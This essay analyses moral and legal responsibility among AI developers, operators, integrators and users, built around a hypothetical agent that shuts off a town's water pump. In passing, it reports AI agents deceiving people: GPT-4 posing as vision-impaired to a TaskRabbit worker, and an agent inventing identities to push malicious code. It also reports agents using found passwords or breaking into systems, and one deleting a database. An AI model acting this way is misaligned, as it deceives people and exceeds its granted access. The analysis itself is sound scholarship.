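# Who is responsible when an AI system is given control of actions: its developer, its operator or its integrator

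## The parties, the connection and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools. Its core is an AI model, today usually a large language model, which on its own produces only text. Other software has to turn that text into a payment, a deleted file or a command to a machine. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries.

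When an AI agent does harm, several companies have usually contributed. One trained the model, another runs the service, and perhaps a third gave the agent the power to act. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and lawyers disagree about which of these companies is responsible. One answer is that whoever chose to connect the system to the action is responsible. Judging that answer requires being clear about what the connection consists of and what people mean by "responsible".

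Four roles matter. The *developer* trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The *operator* puts the model into service as a working system and runs it. The *integrator* connects the system to something it can act on, such as an account, a payment service or a machine. The *user* gives the running system a task.

### The pump

A hypothetical case illustrates the roles. Company A trains a language model and sells access to it. Company B builds an agent service on A's model and runs it for business customers. Company C, which supplies water to a town, buys B's service and connects it to a pump's controller without requiring a person to approve the agent's commands. One night an employee of C asks the agent to keep the pumping station's electricity costs down. The agent shuts off the pump, and homes lose water.

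A is the developer, B the operator, C the integrator, and C's employee the user. Nobody at the three companies wanted the water to stop. The story leaves open why the agent sent the command. Possible causes include a flaw in A's training, a careless standing instruction from B, and C's misleading description of the pump, and each would implicate a different company.

### How text becomes an action

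The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it in explaining the procedure to customers of the company, which develops the Claude models. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop for that company's models. In the pump example it would run like this:

1. B's software sends the model the employee's request, together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and the inputs it accepts. One entry, which C wrote, is for switching the pump.
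2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the pump tool and gives the input "off".
3. The surrounding software reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. That code presents a credential (a secret key or token that proves the sender's authority) to the pump's controller, a small industrial computer, and the controller stops the motor.
5. The software sends the result back to the model as text, and the model outputs either another tool call or a final answer.

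Each party makes its choices at a different point in this loop. A makes its choices long before the night in question, when it trains the model and so determines how readily the model outputs a stop command in a situation like this one. A developer can also shape the tools. Anthropic, for example, publishes ready-made specifications for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop or browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact specifications. The customer's code still executes the commands.

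B chooses the tools and standing instructions that go into each request. OpenAI lets the builder of an application limit the model to a subset of the tools, force it to use a particular one, or forbid tool calls. B also decides whether its software checks permissions at every call or only once, when the system starts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against checking only once, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

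C decides what the credential can do and whether a person must confirm a command before it reaches the controller. It can also narrow the model's choices by how it designs the tool. OpenAI advises builders not to let the model fill in what their code already knows. A refund tool, for example, takes the order number from the program and leaves the model only the decision to refund. C could likewise have offered a tool that lowers the pump's speed within safe limits and has no "off" setting. The employee chooses how to word the task and whether to give it to the agent.

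C has ignored most of the guidance that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote with eight other agencies for companies that run physical plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends limiting AI's active control of plant equipment where no human is in the loop, and keeping a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

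In the loop, the model only requests an action, and somebody else's code carries it out. Code of this kind executes whatever call arrives unless someone has written a check into it, and in the pump example nobody did. The division of labour between the two programs therefore doesn't settle how responsibility is divided between the companies behind them, and the developer's part doesn't necessarily end with the model's text. However, as Anthropic explains, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the description and the results that come back. If C's description read "sets pump state" and didn't mention the town at the other end of the pipe, the model had very little information to which it could apply A's training.

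One company may fill several roles. Anthropic runs its web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and a single customer request can set off several searches before any answer comes back. In these cases the developer also operates part of the system and supplies part of its connection to the outside world. A water company that downloaded a free model, ran it on its own machines and connected it to its own pumps would be both operator and integrator. The roles can also be divided further. If C hires a contractor to do the wiring, C still made the decision to connect the system, but the contractor may have made the mistakes.

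### The word "operator"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "operator". The EU AI Act defines an operator as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor" (European Commission, *Article 3*), which covers nearly every business in the chain. A provider, roughly, develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the breadth is deliberate because it let lawmakers write common provisions for all operators and still attach separate duties to each role. The Act's 2026 amendment did not change the definition, as shown in Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text of July 2026, *Subject matter, scope, definitions,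 AI literacy*.

The Act has no exact term for the integrator. The closest is "downstream provider", a company that builds a *model* into an AI system, as B does. C instead connects a finished system to a pump, and on the definitions alone C is a deployer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives "operator" a much narrower meaning. It uses the term for companies and individuals who access Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build products. Many of them also choose the tools and supply the credentials, which makes them integrators too. The label depends on a party's position in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is. A lone programmer who builds an app and then uses it is both operator and user, and when one copy of Claude sends instructions to other copies, it counts as their operator or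 user. In CISA's guidance, "owners and operators" are the utilities, although the same document calls the staff who watch the alarms operators too.

| Text | Whom it calls "operator" | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost every business in the supply chain | A, B and C |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whoever builds on the model through the programming interface | B |
| CISA's guidance | The utility; in places, its control-room staff | C and its employees |

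The meaning of "developer" varies in a similar way. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes execution as "developer-controlled", but the developer there is the person building the application, who may never have trained a model. A claim that "the operator is responsible" or "the developer stays in control" therefore means little unless the reader knows how its source uses these terms. Below, "operator" always means the party in B's position and "developer" the party in A's.

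### Three ways to have access

*Granted access* is a power to act that someone deliberately gave the system, even if they did so carelessly. In the story, C grants the agent power over the pump. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical organisation that gives an agent for installing software updates broad write access across its file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because the permissions the organisation granted allow it.

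*Mistaken access* is a power that the system had because of an error. Suppose C meant to let the agent only read the pump's sensors, but the account it set up inherited an engineer's permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists misconfiguration and unintended inheritance of roles among the ways an agent ends up with more rights than it needs. It also lists overly broad permissions, which makes sense for security staff, who have to remove the excess rights whatever their origin. For questions of blame, the two need separating, because only with overly broad permissions did somebody decide that the agent should have the power.

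*Self-obtained access* is a power that the system found or made for itself while pursuing a task. In this version, C gives the agent only the maintenance records, but the agent comes across an engineer's password in an old file, logs in to the controller and stops the pump. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may bypass their instructions to reach an objective and chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated. Such behaviour could lead to self-obtained access.

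The border between mistaken access and access the agent obtained itself is not perfectly sharp, since someone at C left the password exposed, which was also an error. A workable test is whether the agent already held the power when it began the task or had to take some step to get it. How the agent got its access matters a good deal for the argument that whoever connected the system is responsible. With granted access, an identifiable party decided to make the connection. With mistaken access, a party connected the system but did not decide to give it that particular power. Where the agent obtained the access itself, C had decided to give it some access, but never access to the pump.

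### What "responsible" can mean

The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates the main senses of responsibility with a story about a laboratory. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is *causally* responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also *morally* responsible, which makes it fitting to blame her. Even if no accident happens, she can be responsible for the safety of the room, meaning that it is her job to check the tubes for cracks. The chapter calls this third sense *role* responsibility. It is a duty to prevent harm, while the other two senses concern harm already done.

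These senses of responsibility are connected. According to the chapter, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, though they can do so indirectly, as when one person gives an order and another carries it out. A person who fails in a duty that comes with their role may also deserve blame.

Moral responsibility requires more than a causal part in the outcome, usually control and knowledge. In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) set three conditions for a moral agent: adequate control over the situation, the ability to foresee what an action will lead to, and the ability to judge that outcome as good or bad. We can assume that companies run by competent adults meet the third condition, so disputes between them are mostly about the first two. What a party *could* have known counts as well as what it did know, so C can't excuse itself by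 never having asked what the agent might do.

All three companies and the employee helped cause the dry taps, and formal models can assign a degree to each contribution. Control and knowledge are harder to assign because they are divided among them. C controlled the credential and knew that the pump supplied the town, but it probably had no way to inspect the model. A controlled the training and may know how often its model issues commands that nobody asked for, but it had never heard of this pump. B saw the tool calls and could have held one back if it had understood what the pump was for.

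The agent itself is not a serious candidate at present. To be morally responsible, it would have to be capable of being affected in some way by praise and blame, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* finds no such capacity in today's machines. If no person or company meets the conditions for responsibility either, there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning harm that nobody is to blame for. The chapter distinguishes this from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are to blame and it is hard to work out their shares. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One man had left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. On the facts given so far, the pump case looks more like the ferry case than a responsibility gap, though some philosophers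 think that the agent's autonomy changes the case.

The forward-looking duty is easier to share, because one party's having it does not reduce anyone else's. CISA tells utilities to agree on roles and responsibilities with the AI system's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. It also asks AI vendors to disclose any sign they find that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. So C can have a duty to the town to include an approval step, while A has a duty to warn C of any such sign.

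*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. The law sometimes makes a party pay without finding it at fault, and it does not hold every blameworthy party liable. Statutes also impose duties of their own. Sileno and Zurek use "liability" to mean being the one to blame or praise, which is closer to moral responsibility as defined here.

### "Primary" responsibility

When several parties are involved, people tend to ask who is *primarily* responsible. That word adds a further ambiguity, because it can refer to the party most to blame, the party that must answer to the victim first (regardless of who ends up bearing the cost), or the party best placed to prevent the harm.

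Anthropic's constitution, for example, describes the company as having "primary responsibility for Claude", but also says that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use within their own platforms. These statements don't conflict, because the first is about the model and the second is about its use. The first also appears in a passage on whose instructions Claude should trust most, so it is hard to read it as accepting blame for a particular accident.

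In the pump example, the three meanings of responsibility can apply to three different companies. The households pay their water bills to C and have probably never heard of A or B, so C is the natural party to answer to them first. If A had seen its model shut down equipment in tests and kept quiet about it, A might be the most to blame. B might be best placed to prevent the next such accident, if a single default setting in its service would make every customer's agent wait for a person before switching anything off. Being first on any of these counts does not make a company the only one responsible. C could bear more of the blame than either A or B, but less than half of the total.

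## The moral argument that whoever connected the system is responsible

In the pump example, A's model would only ever have produced text if nobody had given it anything to control. C gave it the pump. It is natural to conclude that C is the company most to blame, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. An AI model that nobody has connected to anything can do no harm in the world.
2. The integrator connected the model by a free and informed choice.
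3. Whoever makes a harm possible by a free and informed choice bears primary responsibility for it.
4. The integrator therefore bears primary responsibility for the harm.

"Primary" means "most to blame" here.

### Published versions

Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, came close to the argument in 2023 in Bangor University's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*. Thierry had felt relaxed about AI while it only advised people, but began to worry at the prospect of AI with "executive" power, such as a system that makes a company's bank transfers instead of suggesting how to fix its accounts. Thierry says AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this "depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". Thierry was warning people about decisions they might make, and didn't say which of them would be to blame afterwards.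 For example, the company that sells an agent able to make payments and the company that gives it a bank account both help to put AI in control.

The blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did* blames a man who had reported that a coding agent deleted his company's production database, the live data that its service ran on. He had asked the agent to explain itself. The blogger thinks he should have asked why a single command could delete everything. The blogger compares such a command to a self-destruct button on a car's dashboard, which a toddler will press sooner or later, and sees no point in questioning the toddler afterwards.

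The post rests on the *tool view*, which holds that people must answer for what an AI system does because it is an artefact that people make and use. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson has defended this view for many years. In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime argued that AI poses the same kinds of threat as factories, advertising and weapons. In *Piercing the AI veil* (2025), Bryson complains that people discuss "responsibility gaps" as if AI were a newly discovered species, when it is a technology that people can design and use well or badly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* also objects to describing work with AI as "collaboration", arguing that collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility.

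The tool view helps the connection argument because, if the agent is a tool, its "decision" to stop the pump takes no blame away from the people involved. But the view doesn't settle which of those people are responsible. Bryson helped to write a set of British principles of robotics, which appeared online in 2011 and turned Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws for robots into five rules for people. Three of the rules concern the developer's responsibility, and only two concern the owner's or operator's. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, also calls AI a tool and draws attention to the people with commercial interests who built it. Wasserziehr warns that they can dodge responsibility more easily when the rest of us humanise their product.

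With ordinary tools, we blame the user for misuse and the maker for defects. If an employee asks an AI agent to reduce an electricity bill and it does so by cutting off a town's water, the failure is hard to classify as either. The agent did what the employee asked, but any competent engineer would have known not to do it that way.

### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) develops a related argument in more detail, using the example of a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. Normally the robots build the car in the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. One day the robots find that a part is missing, improvise a substitute and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio admits that holding the person wholly responsible for this second car may go too far, because they could neither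 foresee nor control the improvisation. But in Calderonio's view the robots didn't decide anything either, since they were running a program that had allowed for adaptation from the beginning.

Calderonio then considers a well-known case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander had control, because they could have left the weapon off, and knowledge, because anyone who activates such a weapon can foresee that it may make errors. The act of pressing the button therefore contains the "last relevant will" that contributed to the death.

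People sometimes object that when we delegate a task to an AI system, the system takes on responsibility for it, as any delegate does. Calderonio replies that a program cannot refuse a task, so it never accepts one and no responsibility passes to it. If a programmer added a rule that let the system disregard instructions at random, Calderonio says, the will behind the refusal would be the programmer's.

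That last answer makes it harder to use the start button to clear the developer. If the programmer's will is behind a refusal, then A's training is presumably behind an agent's tendency to switch off pumps, and the person who pressed the button is no longer the only one whose will counts. The button also points to the wrong party for the connection argument. In the pump example, C's employee pressed it by giving the agent a task, and may not even have known that the agent could reach the pump.

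### When a later choice displaces an earlier one

Calderonio gives the last human choice special weight because nothing would have happened without it, but the same is true of A's training. Premise 3 has the same problem. A and C both made free choices that made the harm possible, so the premise alone doesn't show that either is more responsible. A defender of the connection argument needs a reason why the later choice should count for more.

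The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered a theory of causation in 1959, in a study of how judges and ordinary people talk about causes. Summers (2018) explains it in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. Every event has many necessary conditions. A fire needs oxygen, but people don't call the oxygen its cause unless the fire broke out somewhere that normally excludes oxygen, such as a special laboratory. They reserve the word "cause" for something abnormal, like a lightning strike, or for a free and deliberate human act.

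Suppose a smoker throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second person caused the forest fire and the smoker did not. If a light breeze had fanned the flames instead, they would still consider the smoker the cause. Summers reports that psychologists later tested versions of the example, and participants gave a person who fanned the flames more causal weight than the wind.

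On Hart and Honoré's account, a later act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate, informed and "intended to exploit the situation" that the earlier event created. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, points out that the later actor must also not be working in concert with the earlier one. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams put the underlying idea more bluntly, writing that only "the final wielder of human autonomy" and any accomplices are responsible for the result.

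C connected the AI system freely and on purpose. Whether C was informed is open to dispute, but C's intention is the bigger obstacle to counting the connection as such an act. The person with the petrol wanted a bigger fire, whereas C wanted a pump that needed less attention. C did mean to exploit A's model, in the sense of getting some use out of it, but Hart and Honoré gave a special place to acts "intended to bring about what in fact happens", and C never intended dry taps. C is more like someone who empties a bucket onto the bracken thinking it contains water. On this principle, connecting a system breaks the chain only if the integrator does it in order to cause harm.

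C could still displace A as the responsible party by behaving abnormally. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet. The law is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for that theft, because it departs so far from the norm. C also departed from a norm when it ignored CISA's advice on pumps and other plant. If its conduct was reckless enough, A could fairly say that no developer should have to plan for such a customer, but ordinary carelessness would probably not be enough.

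The agent's command doesn't break the chain as a free human act would. According to the same entry, the law treats killing someone with a spring-gun, a trap that fires by itself, as killing them directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, calls it a "fiction" that autonomous AI action breaks the chain of human or institutional accountability. At most, a command might break the chain if it were so bizarre that it counted as an abnormal event, like a bridge collapsing under an ambulance.

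Some philosophers reject the principle itself. Joel Feinberg held that the more expectable human behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal chain. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends this rule with the case of *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over a former lover. After months of treatment, doctors ruled out any improvement, and he chose euthanasia in Belgium. Although his choice was careful and informed, the article attributes his death to her as well, because she had given him an overwhelming reason to seek it. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to the jury, but the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

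Feinberg's rule counts against A, because a developer that publishes instructions for connecting its model to tools can readily expect customers to do so. *Causation in the Law* distinguishes giving people an opportunity to do something from giving them a reason to do it. We bear more of the risk of what we gave others a reason to do. A developer that sells a model able to call tools gives C an opportunity, and one that also advertises the model as fit to run a pumping station gives C a reason as well.

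### The unlocked tap

A British pollution case resembles the pump example. The Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. A containment wall surrounded the tank, but the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall, apparently because it was more convenient to draw diesel there. The tap had no lock. In March 1995 somebody, possibly a stranger with a grudge, opened it, and all the diesel ran into the drum, the yard and then the river.

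The House of Lords upheld Empress's conviction for causing pollution in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). Lord Hoffmann advised magistrates that a defendant can have caused pollution even if someone else caused it too, and that a third party's act cancels the defendant's causal role only if it is extraordinary. The High Court applied the same test in *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003), after a milk tanker's tyre blew out on a motorway. Debris sheared off a delivery pipe, and about 4,000 litres of milk escaped, some of it into a brook. The judges found nothing extraordinary enough to break the chain of causation.

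An integrator that bypasses a safeguard for convenience is in much the same position as Empress Car. C therefore can't avoid responsibility by pointing to its employee's badly worded request, and perhaps not even by pointing to an intruder's. This supports the connection argument against shifting the blame from C to the user. But under the same test, C's act doesn't cancel A's contribution, because connecting models to equipment is becoming ordinary. The case is weaker evidence about blame than about causation, because the prosecution did not have to prove fault. The House of Lords also said in 2007 that it had not meant to lay down general rules in *Empress Car*.

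### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 is nearly true, though a model that can only send messages may still act through people. In an experiment that Calderonio recounts, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites, by pretending to be a person with a vision impairment. But the researchers had given GPT-4 a server and a browser and had nudged it with suggestions twice, so somebody had connected it there too. Premise 1 still establishes little, because the connection was necessary for the harm only as oxygen is for a fire, and the training and the pump were necessary too.

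One objection to premise 2 is that the integrator may not know how the model behaves. Porter (2021) observes in a thesis on autonomous systems that unforeseen harms support the claim that people lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. A defender can reply that C needed to foresee only the kind of harm, not the agent's exact reasoning, and that a water company that gives any software an "off" command can foresee that the taps could run dry.

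This reply works unless A caused C's ignorance. If A had kept quiet about shutdowns in its own tests, it could hardly defend itself by pointing to C's "informed" choice. *Causation in the Law* explains that criminal courts treat a person who acts through a deceived "innocent agent" as having acted directly. A's silence would also shift blame toward A, though silence is not quite deception. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues similarly about systems that create further agents to do parts of a task. If the developer's design prevents the user from seeing what those agents do, the user's failure to step in is a foreseeable result of that design and doesn't excuse the developer.

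Premise 3 attracts more objections, since C was not the only party to choose. A may have trained its model to call tools and sold it for that purpose, in which case C did what A wanted. But carmakers also sell cars for people to drive, and we still blame drivers for many crashes. A also knew nothing about this pump. The comparison favours A as long as the model behaves as a careful buyer would expect. If it doesn't, A is more like the maker of a car whose brakes fail.

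Training and releasing the model were free choices too. *Operational Agency* treats the later wrongs of a high-risk system as "the very materialization of the risk the developer created". Even deliberate misuse by someone else doesn't automatically clear the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its restrictions). To argue that this user broke the chain of causation, the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the jailbreak happened and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient.

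The connection argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on whose choice came last. A's choice gave a general capability to many customers, most of whom may do nothing dangerous with it, while C's choice exposed one particular town. C also knew what was at the other end of the pipe and could have left out the "off" setting. These are good reasons to presume that C is more to blame than A, though evidence about what A knew or told its customers can overturn that presumption.

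Somebody also chose to build a controller that obeys anyone with the right credential. The self-destruct button in the database post supports this objection, since drivers don't install their own dashboards. One reader of the post argued similarly that the company had not built the delete command and was only a customer of the hosting platform that had. The reader blamed the platform and the other providers for false promises. Another reader replied that the platform had been fairly clear about the limits of its backups.

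The objection is weaker for the pump. Engineers need to be able to stop a pump, so pumps normally have an off switch. C departed from routine by letting a language model operate the switch. The controller's manufacturer would deserve some of the blame if it had sold the product as safe to use with AI agents.

### The pump under three kinds of access

The argument is strongest for granted access. C picked the pump, wrote the tool's description and left out an approval step, so C is the company most to blame unless another company misled it. But suppose B had told its customers that the service never shut anything down without a person's approval, knowing this was false, and C connected the pump because it believed B. B would then be most to blame, even though C made the connection.

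Premise 2, as stated, is false when access is granted by mistake. C chose to let the agent read the sensors but never chose to let it stop the pump. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, says this kind of error commonly happens when someone connects an agent to a database with whichever login is handy, and that login happens to allow changes to the data. "Nobody decides to grant destructive power," it writes. A defender of the argument can reply that C was careless, and often that will be enough to blame C. But the blame is then for failing to check, so it belongs to whoever should have checked. If B's installation program had requested more rights than it showed on the screen, the error would be mainly B's.

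The argument is weakest where the agent found an engineer's password in an old file and logged in to the controller, because C had connected the agent only to the maintenance records. One could extend Calderonio's reasoning about the commander to make anyone who starts an autonomous system answerable for whatever it does, but that would be too broad. Every customer of an agent service would then be primarily responsible for any break-in by its agent, however little access the customer had given it.

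C may still be careless for leaving a password where an agent could read it, especially now that testers have seen agents take harmful steps nobody asked for. How much that carelessness matters depends on the model. Feinberg asked how much of a human act comes from the strength of the trigger and how much from the person who responds to it, and we can ask something similar about the model. If almost any model would have used the password, the exposed file explains most of what happened and C looks worse. If most models would have left it alone, A's training explains more of what happened, and we would blame the wrong company if we followed the connection argument.

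### "Going rogue"

When an AI system obtains access by itself, journalists often describe it as "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that the phrase is convenient for AI companies, because humans no longer seem responsible if the public believes that agents act on their own. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also objects to the phrase, and said of a case involving Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

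Seth's description doesn't fit every case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute said the risks had appeared "without specific prompting". People had built the agent, connected it and set it a task, but on this account nobody had told it to invent identities.

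Saying that an agent only followed orders can mislead as much as saying that it went rogue, because it blames whoever gave the order and ignores how the developer trained the agent. Kate Crawford, who studies AI and society, describes a "shell game" in which people ask whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user is responsible, and everyone can answer that they don't know yet. She calls this "accountability laundering". A developer can use the connection argument in the same way, by telling every injured person that the customer chose to connect the system.

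A plain account of the pump case, without either description, would be that an engineer left a password in an old file, C gave the agent that file, B's software ran the login without checking it, and A had released a model that uses passwords it finds.

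## Moral arguments for holding the developer or operator responsible, or no one

A is an obvious company to blame when the agent got its access by itself, because A released the model that used the engineer's password. But the case against A applies however the agent came to control the pump, because A shaped the model's tendencies, probably knows more about them than anyone else, and earns money from every customer who connects the model to something. The case against B is that it was running the agent that night and could have stopped it. Some philosophers think that both cases can fail, and that sometimes nobody is to blame for what machines of this kind do.

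### The developer shaped the model

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares AI models to the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down as its engineer intended, even when the engineer is absent. A model's judgement similarly comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its outputs and drafted its guiding principles. Many of them never worked for the developer, but the developer selected what they contributed.

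Singhal adds that a flaw in any of these sources reaches every deployment of the model at once, unless a later check catches it. A flaw in A's training could therefore stop pumps in many towns, and A is the company best placed to remove it. A can also test its model on thousands of simulated pumping stations before releasing it, whereas C sees only what happens at its own.

The point about profit is weaker, because blame requires that A did something wrong. A power company earns money when somebody uses an electric saw carelessly, but we don't blame it for the injuries. Profit may still be a good reason to make A pay for some of the damage, and it shows that A could have afforded more testing.

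The most serious objection is that the harm may have been unforeseeable. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) imagine a tool-maker who uses somebody else's model to build an agent that breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses. The tool-maker adds the best safeguards available so that the agent attacks only the systems it is meant to test. Later, someone replaces the model with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated this when the tool-maker did the work. Blaming the tool-maker would mean "backdating accountability" to a time when the tool-maker had neither the knowledge nor the means to prevent the harm.

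Happe and colleagues therefore separate foreseeable harms from emergent ones. With an emergent harm, the tool-maker still helped cause the harm and may still have duties that come with the role, but the grounds for blame are weaker. In the pump example, the tool-maker is B, which built its service on A's model. If A replaced the model one weekend and B's old checks stopped working, B would have a reasonable excuse, at least until it had a chance to test the new version. A would not have that excuse, since it could have tested the new version before making the switch. The thought experiment supports excusing whoever acted before the danger was knowable, but it leaves open whether those who acted later should have known.

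How much a developer could foresee also depends on how precisely we describe the harm. A couldn't have predicted that its model would stop this pump on this night. But if C needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, the same standard should apply to A, and an agent using a password it wasn't given is a general kind of harm. It has also become easier to foresee. Happe and colleagues mention incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. A developer that releases an agent after reading about those incidents can't easily claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

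A developer may owe something even when it has a good excuse. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window apologise and offer to pay, and we'd think badly of them if they only explained that they hadn't thrown the ball. On this view, A would at least have to explain what its model did and fix it.

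### The operator was running it

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the settled practice for ordinary machines. Whoever puts a machine into operation is responsible for the consequences as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual marks the boundary, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do and so has control over it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

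Matthias uses "operator" to mean whoever puts the machine to work, which describes C at least as well as B. The argument for singling out B is that A and C had already made their choices, but B's software read the command while the pump was still running, and B could have written a check that held the command back.

Happe and colleagues support a related view by analogy with the law of principals and agents, under which a person who delegates a task remains responsible for the delegate's foreseeable actions. They conclude that whoever uses an autonomous hacking tool can never pass all responsibility to the companies that made it, provided the tool contains no hidden malicious instructions and the model has no backdoor. This argument applies to C and its employee as well as B, because each delegated a task.

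Blaming B is problematic because the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. Matthias argues that supervision can fail because the machine may have better information than the person watching it, or may work too fast, like a program directing 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He adds that if a human expert could check every decision, nobody would need the machine. B's engineers would also have struggled to tell when to stop the machine if nobody had told them what the pump was for.

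B can partly address this by designing its checks in advance. If agents have to wait for approval by default, B doesn't need an engineer watching every command. So B may be to blame for leaving out that default, or for selling a service it knew it couldn't supervise. That blame would be for how B designed the service, so it would apply equally if nothing had gone wrong.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

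Matthias thought that learning machines would make the settled practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible unworkable. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, which requires knowing roughly what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own rules, so no manual can list its behaviour, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will learn. Giving up such machines isn't realistic because we need them for tasks that simpler programs can't handle. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can justly be blamed for what the machine does.

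One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

The obvious objection is that the lift's designers knew it would make mistakes. Matthias himself stresses that errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error, and that its creator has to permit them, but he answers that this knowledge is only statistical. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't tell anyone which lift will fail or when. But drunk drivers also know only the odds, and we blame them when they hit someone. If a company knowingly took too high a risk, being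 unable to predict the particular accident is a poor excuse. Matthias's argument is much more persuasive when the risk was reasonable and the company told its customers about it.

A responsibility gap is also less likely in the pump case than in the lift case, because a language model usually stays the same after its release until the developer replaces it. A could therefore have tested the same model that C later used. The model would be used with files and tools that A had never seen, which limited what A could predict, but less than if the model had kept changing for months in C's pumping station.

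Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Sparrow's three suspects

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken its target. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial for the machine's act.

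He first considers the programmers, and thinks it would be unfair to blame them unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and then whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

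Officers who order an artillery barrage are held responsible for shells that miss their target, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow objects that shells don't select their own targets. If an autonomous weapon really does, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and at some point, Sparrow argues, holding the officer responsible becomes unfair.

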